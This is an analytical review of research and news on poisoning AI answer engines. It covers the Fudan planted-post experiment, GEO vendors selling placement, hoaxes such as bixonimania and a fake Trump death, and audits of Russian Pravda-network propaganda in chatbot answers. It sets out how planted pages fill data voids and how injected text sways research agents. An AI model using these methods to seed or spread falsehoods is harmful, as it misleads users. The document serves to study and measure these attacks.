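In April 2026, the Fudan team tried to open accounts and post harmless test messages on 22 publishing platforms behind frequently cited sites. The barriers to both steps were low or medium on 15 of the platforms, and review took minutes or caused no visible delay on 18.

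Some of the most-cited platforms were harder to publish on. Reddit requires a record of earlier participation, and its strict moderators delete posts. Toutiao, Doubao's top source, requires a certification that depends on having enough followers. Yahoo accepts articles only from partner media.

Liu and colleagues call the underlying problem a citation-governance gap. The people who run a website decide what may appear there, and the answer engine selects which of the site's pages to cite, but neither necessarily checks whether a post is good enough to be the basis of an answer. A shopping forum may have no reason to remove one post among thousands about a gadget that doesn't exist, yet that post may be the only evidence for an engine's answer.

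Baidu owns both Baijiahao and Wenxin, so it could in principle use what its moderators know about an account when choosing what to cite. For most other pairs of platform and engine, the engine's operator sees the post but not the account's login history or the platform's earlier complaints about the account.

### More copies and deleted pages

The team also tested whether more posts on one site bring more citations. It invented six parts for a powered exoskeleton and published between one and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese portal. The single article received 24 citations, two articles received 61, and 20 articles received 128.

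Each invention had a different number of articles, so the increase may partly reflect how easy each name was to search for. The figures also count citations rather than answers. The team put five questions to each of the ten engines, and at least three engines cited nothing for the invention with 20 articles. If the team asked each question once, all 128 citations appeared in at most 35 answers, or nearly four per answer. About 24 answers cited the single article planted for another invention. The extra copies, which all had the same origin, therefore seem mostly to have added links to each answer rather than reached many more answers.

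The researchers also tested the effect of removing the planted pages by deleting all 27 original articles after the eleventh day and continuing their daily questions until the fifteenth. Citations fell, and those on the programmers question were gone by the twelfth day. But Doubao kept citing the deleted pages about the Cactus Gravity Protocol throughout the last four days, and several other engines cited them occasionally. These engines were presumably using stored copies or an outdated index.

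Four days is too short to show how long such citations last. While they last, the answer still presents the claim as sourced, but a user who follows the link finds no page to check.

### Paying somebody else to do it

Generative engine optimization (GEO) companies sell this kind of placement. The Fudan team found 13 vendors, and the English-language ones advertised prices from $29 to $2,500 a month. It is unclear how many of the 13 offer to place posts across many sites, because the paper gives the number as three in its text but marks six in its table.

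The team bought one vendor's cheapest option, for $14, to promote an invented imaging method called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. The test covered one purchase, one topic and one engine, so it shows that the service can work but not how often it does.

The vendor's accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses, and four of the 13 posts were on Toutiao, one of the platforms where the team had found high barriers for new accounts. A test with new accounts therefore understates what a paying customer can do. The purchase also left pages that the researchers could not delete, so they had to ask the vendor and the platforms to remove them.

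China's state broadcaster, CCTV, reported on the GEO trade on 15 March 2026. For its program, an industry insider used GEO software to promote the Apollo-9, a nonexistent wristband with a claimed "black hole-level battery life". Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days after the software produced more than ten fake articles. One provider told CCTV that it had served over 200 clients and guaranteed a top-three placement, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026).

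The trade continued after it was exposed. Beijing Youth Daily found in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that vendors had switched to blander descriptions such as "source management". Vendors typically demonstrate success by asking an engine about the client before and after the campaign. Answers vary between runs, so a single before-and-after comparison proves little.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger operation. They ordered articles for a fictitious company and, starting from two accounts that published them, identified and analyzed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms. They inferred that these accounts had published 466,357 promotional articles, mostly for ordinary consumer goods and services. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but those on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, had a median of nine followers.

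The researchers then asked nine engines shopping questions and traced the cited pages. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The figure rises to 20% if it includes copies on other sites and every page that names the client, though some of the pages naming the client will be genuine coverage. The network had targeted these questions, so neither figure applies to AI answers in general.

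In a second set of questions, the engines named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%. Unlike PedoSAT, the clients are real companies that an engine might name anyway. Tang and colleagues had no record of the answers from before the campaigns, so they can't say how many of the client mentions the network caused. One case suggests a strong influence. In two of three runs, Wenxin described road-bike makers as "one king and four queens", a phrase from the network's articles in which the king is one of its clients.

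### Empty topics and crowded ones

The Fudan results are good evidence that in a data void, where nothing has been published on a subject, a few posts on well-chosen websites can supply the answer on most major engines within a week. Guerra and colleagues found the same weakness with just one planted page per story, and those pages appeared in 31% of 504 answers. Only 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used a page contained a warning or hedge, so most users would not have known how little evidence supported the claim.

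However, these rates apply only to people who ask about the invention by name, and nobody asks about the Cactus Gravity Protocol without having heard of it. Guerra and colleagues assume that the attacker has already spread the name.

Existing coverage may well protect an answer, but comparing the concept with the programmers question can't show this, because the two differed in subject and in the kind of question the team asked, as well as in how much had been published. Liu and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes.

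The invented keyboard was as unknown as the Cactus Gravity Protocol, yet only three engines cited it. Questions about buying a keyboard probably lead an engine to pages about real keyboards, so a planted page can have many competitors even when no other page mentions the invented product.

Adoption is also harder to detect on a contested subject. If an engine adopted an article's view that junior programmers will lose their jobs but left out the 91.3% figure, the team's method would miss it. The 3.5% adoption rate for that topic may therefore be too low.

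Comparing more topics would not solve the problem unless they were closely matched. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, engines cited a story about green jackets at an AI summit in all nine answers, but cited a story about renamed health-data rules, on the same established website, in only one of nine. Differences between individual stories accounted for about 37% of the variation that the measured factors did not explain. A fair test would keep the subject the same and change only the amount of coverage. But on a well-covered subject such as vaccines, that test would require publishing falsehoods that real people might find and believe.

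The Apollo-9 demonstration suggests that planted falsehoods may also spread on subjects that already have many sources. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that a chatbot recommended the fake wristband to users who had only asked for smart wristbands to buy, even though there are plenty of real ones. But CCTV did not report how many queries it tried and used no controls, so its demonstration can't show how often this would happen.

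Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied well-covered subjects, such as investment advice, antivirus software and restaurants, without posting anything online. They put questions to research agents, which are programs that run many searches and write a long report. Different questions on a subject often led the agents to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to. The researchers intercepted the search results and added a short promotional text, in some cases only 13 words, to one of them. When an agent received the altered result, its report mentioned the promoted name 38% to 51% of the time.

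A well-covered subject can therefore be vulnerable if the agents keep returning to one page that anyone can edit. The simulation did not include moderators, who might have removed a planted comment before any search engine stored it, but only if they knew to look for it. After early publicity about the research, a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized that it was already a target and changed its moderation practices.

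## A fake disease, a fake champion and a fake presidential death

The best-known planted falsehoods in AI answers come from single demonstrations, without the controls or repeated questions of the Fudan experiment. A medical researcher invented a disease, a journalist falsely named himself a champion hot-dog eater, and a group of pranksters made up the death of the US president. Live AI systems repeated all three claims, though anyone who read the pages behind them could have seen they were absurd.

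### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in a language model. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she had in mind Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that developers use to train most commercial models. Her team invented a disease called bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and darkens the skin around them.

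The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. That article draws on a Nature report that made the experiment widely known two years later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT describe the disease |
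| 26 April 2024 | First preprint |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal Cureus retracts a paper that cited the invented disease |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |

The disease's name was the first clue, since doctors use "-mania" only for psychiatric conditions. The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and he worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab and credited the Sideshow Bob Foundation with some of the funding. In the methods section, they wrote, "This entire paper is made up," and added that the 50 participants were too.

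Even so, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition.

A model may never have received the clues that the disease was fake. Retrieval usually fetches passages, not whole documents, so a question about eyelids could bring up a paragraph on blue light without the admission that the work was made up. Nobody has established that this happened here, and it would not excuse the people who cited the work. A study of dark skin around the eyes, published in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, described bixonimania as an emerging condition and cited one of the preprints. The journal retracted the study eight days before Nature's report.

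Osmanovic Thunström believes the Cureus citation made the disease look more real to language models. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe comparing the models' answers before and after the citation. Once it appeared, a search could in principle return two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. All five trace back to one team in Gothenburg, although they look like three kinds of evidence.

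Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how training data shapes a model, but the first answers almost certainly came through search. Developers collect training text months before they release a model, and the answers of April 2024 came only weeks after the first blog post. Copilot and Gemini could both search the web. Unless their answers date from the last few days of April, no preprint was available yet, and the blog posts alone were enough to produce them. That would be a stronger result than she expected, since she had thought a few blog posts would be too little to have any effect.

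Copilot may have produced the phrase "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" from the question alone, without even a blog post as a source. A model can do this even if the disease's name never appeared in its training data. Gemini's answer, however, mentioned blue light, which must have come from a page or from the user.

Later answers could have come from training data, because models built after spring 2024 may have been trained on the pages. Asking the same questions with search turned off could have settled this, but Osmanovic Thunström does not mention such a test.

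Some of the questions named the disease as if it existed. Others asked only about discolored eyelids and blue light, which is more worrying because a patient might ask the same thing. But when Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, the chatbots first brought up conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after the conversation had ruled out the alternatives and turned to long hours at a screen.

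Chatbots were still suggesting bixonimania in 2025, and several changed their answers after Nature's report, so the falsehood lasted for up to two years. The preprint server has taken both papers down. Searches for the word now return articles about the hoax, including one on Wikipedia, so the data void has in effect closed.

### The hot-dog champion

Early in 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article gave results for the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which never took place. Germain ranked himself first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to be included.

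Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. No developer trains and releases a model in a day, so the claim must have come through search, and its only source was Germain's page.

Three products failed, but two of them belong to Google and use its index, so the three failures were not independent. Claude's better result is also hard to interpret. The model may have treated the page as unreliable, or its search, which appears to run on Brave's index, may never have returned it.

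The topic was an almost perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for it show a flat line. A question about the best hot-dog eaters in tech journalism assumes that somebody has ranked them, but it doesn't include the winner's name, so the engines took at least the name from the page.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his title by publishing an article that declared her the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the AI system she tested still named Germain.

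Germain thinks his version had more weight in search because his BBC article had repeated the claim in order to expose it, and a few blogs had written about it too. If he is right, a debunking helped keep the falsehood in place, whereas Nature's report on bixonimania apparently did the opposite. A simpler explanation is that Germain's page was there first and Notopoulos was competing with an established answer. Her single attempt cannot show which explanation is correct.

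It is unclear how long AI answers kept naming Germain as champion. But he had also written a page about traffic police who excel at Hula-Hooping, and his interviewer at Scientific American typed that subject into Google during the interview. The AI Overview named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic and reduce accidents. The BBC had already published its story, so publicity about one planted page had not stopped Google from using another on the same website.

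Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, who told him that businesses were doing this everywhere. He found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a company's fake study, and financial advice that came from sponsored articles. He also recalls a study in which ChatGPT cited rankings by companies that put themselves first in something like 44% of cases when users asked for the best product of some kind. That figure measures self-promotion rather than falsehood, because a company that ranks itself first isn't necessarily lying.

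### A president dead of rabies

The third falsehood began as a running joke on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will take them for facts. The forum opened in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers by the time of the incident, according to the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. One headline on the forum claimed that US regulators had ruled that a vanilla soy latte was legally a three-bean soup. Another popular claim was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies.

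On 7 June a website called WKNA49 published an expanded version of the joke as news. In its version, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had advised Trump that a bite from the rabid Vance would give him something like "superpowers", and Trump had died of the infection. Tom's Guide calls WKNA49 an official news channel. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI, which fits the story much better. The site's name evidently looked enough like an American station's call sign to mislead the Tom's Guide journalist covering the hoax.

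By 25 June, when the technology site Futurism reported on it, the search engine DuckDuckGo was presenting the death as fact. When a user typed "when did trump die of rabies", Search Assist, which writes short answers above the results, gave the date as 7 June and described the circumstances. It cited the WKNA49 story and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).

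DuckDuckGo says that Search Assist always links to one or two sources, so the two links in this answer were the most it ever shows. The WKNA49 story had copied the claim from Reddit, and the ABC report did not support it, so the claim had only one origin. The ABC link still made the claim look more credible, because a reader who saw what looked like a local station beside a national network would assume that ABC had confirmed the local report.

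The reason Search Assist attached the ABC link is unknown. Perhaps the search step returned the report because it was about Trump, and the model credited it without checking what it supported. Mehri and colleagues warn that displayed links are not a list of what an answer is based on, and this is an extreme example.

The falsehood almost certainly came through search, since Search Assist writes its answers from web pages and the WKNA49 story was less than three weeks old. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, partly excuses DuckDuckGo because its AI features use models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. That excuse applies to the writing of the answer but not to the search step. Before any model could repeat the story, the search step had to select a page from WKNA49 and pass it on as evidence that a sitting president was dead.

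DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the result and promised updates. The false answer was at most 18 days old when Futurism reported it. But the fix didn't affect the supply of false stories. Gray (2026) reported in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* that the forum was still active in August and had grown slightly, to 46,000 followers.

### Questions that assume the answer

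The rabies hoax filled a data void, even though few people get more press coverage than Donald Trump. Many pages from June 2026 reported what Trump was doing that week, but news organizations do not normally publish articles saying that the president hasn't died of rabies. A search that combines his name with death and rabies favors pages that mention all three, and until the press noticed the story, most of those pages were the hoax and its copies.

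The question "When did Trump die of rabies?" rests on the false premise that he did, so the only correct response is to reject it. This is difficult for an answer engine because the premise steers its search towards pages that share it. The model then writes its answer from a question and a page that agree with each other, often with nothing in its context to contradict them. An engine that first searched for whether Trump was alive would have found plenty of recent news contradicting WKNA49.

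AI Overviews had trouble with such questions soon after Google launched them in 2024. Germain recalls that when somebody asked how many rocks to eat in a day, the feature recommended at least one small rock and credited geologists at Berkeley. PhoneArena's *Google's AI Overview tells users to eat rocks and glue* reports that another user asked how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, and the answer was one, Barack Obama. The wording of that question suggests that there has been at least one, although strictly speaking it has no false premise, since "none" answers it. A page that repeats the old rumor about Obama matches the wording closely.

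Some tests now count failing to challenge a false premise as an error in itself. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes one that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. The chatbots failed less often than search engines did. The comparison is imperfect, because a search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page offered nothing but false information. Still, the result complicates what search specialists told Germain, that his kind of trick would no longer fool an ordinary search engine. Fact-checkers have published a great deal about propaganda, but nobody had fact-checked the South Dakota hot-dog championship.

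The damage is also limited when the question itself contains the false premise. As with the Cactus Gravity Protocol, hardly anyone asks when Trump died of rabies unless they have already seen the story. How many people a falsehood reaches therefore depends on how many ask a question that can trigger it, as well as on how readily the engine repeats it.

Suppose that 50 people a day ask a chatbot about bixonimania by name, and it confirms the disease to 80% of them, or 40 people. If another 10,000 ask about sore, red eyes and the chatbot mentions bixonimania to 1% of them, it introduces the disease to 100 people who had never heard of it. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a chatbot could do more harm by listing an invented disease last among possible diagnoses than by confirming it to people who ask about it by name.

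### What one success can prove

Each of these cases proves that a particular failure was possible, which is useful to know, especially where a company might have assumed that its system would ignore a paper that declares itself made up. But a single case is very weak evidence of how often such failures happen. If somebody tries something once and it works, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

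Even that range assumes that the person would have reported a failure. On r/poisonai, members post one false headline after another, and reporters write about the one that gets through. If the forum produced 200 such stories, and each independently had a 1% chance of fooling some engine, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Even if about 99% of the stories had failed, the press would very probably still have something to report. Notopoulos's attempt to claim the hot-dog title is one of the few recorded failures, and it probably got publicity because an earlier attempt had succeeded.

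Germain's test is a little more informative than the rabies answer because he tried several systems and reported that one did not repeat the claim. But every result depended on the same page and the same silly subject. Testing a fifth or sixth engine would have shown how widely that page had spread, but not whether a second page would spread as widely.

To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose the questions in advance and count every answer, as Guerra and colleagues did with their 56 invented stories. The company Podqi did this for shopping, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Then it counted the answers that showed a risky shop, meaning one that impersonated a real retailer,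 used the name of a defunct one or sold knockoffs.

Perplexity showed a risky shop in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. If Perplexity followed that overall pattern, it recommended a risky shop in about one of every twelve answers. This estimate is rough because the engines differed. ChatGPT, for instance, gave warnings 24% of the time.

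These rates apply to Podqi's questions, and people who shop mainly for famous brands would probably see fewer bad sites. Smaller brands were the most likely to be replaced by a scam site, as one would expect when few other pages compete with the fake one. Questions about regional websites also seemed to produce more risky answers than other questions. Some of them may have wrongly assumed that a small brand had a website for the region, in which case any page claiming to be that website would belong to someone else.

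## State propaganda in chatbot answers

The rabies hoax came from one internet forum and one fake news site, but governments can publish on a much larger scale. The best-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Researchers agree that the network is very large but disagree about how much it affects chatbot answers.

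### One origin, many websites

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the operation in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 related sites, none of which produced original content. The agency traced them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in 2025, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

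The Pravda sites are the part of this operation aimed at audiences abroad. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted 97 of them at 182 web addresses in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*. Software translates articles and posts them on sites named after countries, languages, organizations and politicians, including one for NATO and one for Emmanuel Macron. If three of these sites carry the same RT story, a chatbot that cites all three still has only one source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that some Wikipedia editors have also cited Pravda sites, which can make the same material look even better supported.

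The often-cited figure of 3.6 million articles a year is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, which counted the articles published by ten of the network's sites over 48 hours and scaled the count up to the whole network. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and the Guinea-Bissau site published three. Because output varies so much between sites, the standard error is about half of the estimate. The true total is probably higher, because the US site, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, a rate of over 600,000 a year.

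Very few people read the network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the network's Telegram channels had a median of eight subscribers.

### What is known about the purpose

The American Sunlight Project concluded from the network's tiny audience that its text was probably written for software. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of text so that large language models (LLMs) will reproduce it. The sites also had no search function and often had broken layouts, but VIGINUM had found that they were optimized for search engines.

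This is inference, and parts of it are weak. Search optimization attracts people as well as crawlers. The project also said that the network began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but NewsGuard dates its launch to April 2022, before that release. The project itself listed two other possible motives, saturating the web and making claims more believable through repetition. Some observers think the aim was to impress the West with Russia's reach, according to *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*.

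Public statements and leaked files provide direct evidence that other Russian operators want to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who runs his own fake news sites, told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". He later boasted that his websites had infected about 35% of the world's artificial intelligence, according to UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions, contain plans for imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks that would shape people's understanding of politics and chatbots' answers about it, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in beSpacific's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*.

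Neither Dougan's remarks nor the leaked plans show what TigerWeb intended. They are also poor evidence of success, because people who run such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

The dispute over the network's effect began in March 2025 with NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda sites had spread, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt asked about the claim neutrally, one assumed it was true, and one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22%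 debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

A third of the prompts were therefore deliberate attempts to obtain a false answer, but NewsGuard reported only the combined rate for all three kinds of prompt. If the deliberate attempts worked 60% of the time, for example, the other two kinds would average about 20%. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious.

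In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

Five of the questions covered claims from NewsGuard's audit, but with different wording. NewsGuard had asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Six of the ten chatbots it tested accepted the premise, although the social network was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it. They also asked almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit. By then, developers could have reacted, and press coverage could have given the chatbots better sources to retrieve. Given these differences, the two rates don't contradict each other.

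Both audits also suggest that chatbots often repeat these claims without citing Pravda. In NewsGuard's audit, 151 answers were false, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a false story on a Pravda site, so at least 63% of the false answers had no such link. In the later audit, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 Pravda citations. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Pravda may have influenced some of the other false answers without being cited, but the same stories were available from the outlets it copies. NewsGuard's 33% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that Pravda had also published, and Pravda's own contribution may have been much smaller.

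Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda to data voids, which are topics with little reliable material. The chatbots never cited Pravda in 96 answers to the study's three questions about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. They cited it 20 times in 160 answers to five questions about obscure claims that had appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as one about 13 American weapons laboratories in Armenia.

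Data voids and manipulation are compatible explanations, though the paper presents them as alternatives. It argues that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while Pravda copies everything. But a network that copies everything will also fill voids, whether or not anyone planned it. The data show fairly well where the propaganda gets through, though 13 questions are few, and asking each one 32 times doesn't add new claims.

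### Later tests

More tests followed in 2026. The Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little mainstream coverage for its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), a study for a NATO research center, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies examined answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

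| Test | Systems | Answers | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 | 450 | Repeats a false claim, with or without a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 | 416 | Confirms a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, via InternetUA | 5 | 3,000 | Supports or amplifies a claim | About 17% |
| GDI | 2 | 256 | Repeats a contested or false claim | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 4 | 18,263 | Cites a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 4.0–34.6% |

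A chatbot's reported failure rate can depend as much on how failure is defined as on which chatbot is tested. In the Demos study, the rate would rise from 17% to 48% if it included the further 31% of answers that used the foundation's claims without mentioning where they came from. NewsGuard (2025) reported a "fail rate" of 40% for June 2025, which combined 28% false answers and 12% non-responses.

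Changes in refusal rates also distort comparisons over time. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard found that false answers rose from 18% of responses in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero after chatbots gained live web search. Among only the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose less, from about 26% to 35%. The share of all responses that debunked the false claim also rose, from about half to 65%.

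Data voids alone cannot explain GDI's rate of 70%. Alyukov and colleagues also asked five questions about claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources, and even if all 21 of their false answers had come from those questions, the rate for them would have been only 13%. GDI tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and counted contested claims as well as false ones. Including contested claims probably explains much of the gap, since they can turn out to be true.

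The newest evidence comes from Greene and Shapiro's study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which they summarize in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). It found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier alarm mainly to small sets of questions, but the high rates are better explained by the choice of questions on which chatbots are likely to fail. A small set makes a rate less certain but doesn't by itself make it too high, and the 13-question audit produced one of the lowest rates.

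### Copies in training data

These tests mostly concern chatbots that can search the web, so they provide little evidence about whether propaganda has changed the models themselves. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched the Common Crawl web archive and found 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release.

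DFRLab then gave the opening sentence of known propaganda articles to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and checked whether it could complete them. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered that site out, or the RT article may have been quoted on many other websites.

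The experiment could not test Pravda properly, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. DFRLab still writes that these articles will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russia. Its own results make that less certain, since a large presence in the archive had no detectable effect in one of its comparisons.

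### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard published a test that compared chatbots with ordinary search. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One question asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had.

NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and recorded the links and any AI summaries above them. Yandex rarely produced summaries, so NPR analyzed only the summaries from the other three.

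NPR checked whether each AI answer began with a correct reply or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classified answers that met all three criteria as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

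When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. A caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of the answer.

The AI summaries also debunked most of the narratives, but less often than the chatbots did. The summaries failed completely most often, followed by the search engines and then the chatbots. Google's summaries did well, Bing's usually failed to debunk the narratives, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

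NPR did not test why the summaries did worse, but the number of sources may be one reason. Google's AI features may run several searches for one question, whereas DuckDuckGo's Search Assist links to only one or two sources. A summary with fewer sources is less likely to include one that contradicts the falsehood. Length may also matter, because a chatbot answer that begins badly can add a caution later and be scored as muddled, while a two-sentence summary has little room for a caution and is more likely to be scored as a complete failure. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the summaries also produced fewer full debunks.

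The comparison is uneven because Google showed a summary for all but three questions, while Bing showed one for fewer than half. NPR therefore had at most 14 Bing summaries to judge. If eight of those 14 failed, the 95% confidence interval for Bing's failure rate would run from 29% to 82%. The questions that triggered a Bing summary may also have been harder or easier than the rest.

The chatbots' advantage over search engines is also uncertain. Yandex, one of the four search engines, may have raised their average failure rate on Russian narratives. But the scoring was generous to search engines, which avoided a failure if they returned a single relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, even if the user never opened it.

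AI answers and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at largely similar rates, so the chatbots' better results probably came from how they used their sources. Claude's sources did seem to matter, however, because state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a claim. Those sites may have caused these failures, or Claude may have both failed and cited them because there was nothing better to retrieve.

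Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. The results therefore shouldn't be read as the share of ordinary users who are misled, but they can still be used to compare products. The failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. This limited fix protects people who ask those questions but may do nothing against the next false narrative.

### How much a published correction helps

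Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots improve after someone publishes a correction. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing the fact check and again afterwards. Most of the errors concerned fake or mislabeled images and videos in the news, so the test is more relevant to corrections than to state propaganda.

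In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, some shared by several models. It found 33 before publication and six afterwards. Five of the six were old errors that at least one model was still making. In the sixth, Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani but denied that he was mayor of New York. Assuming Full Fact repeated every question, the models stopped making the original error on 28 of the 33 claims, or 85%.

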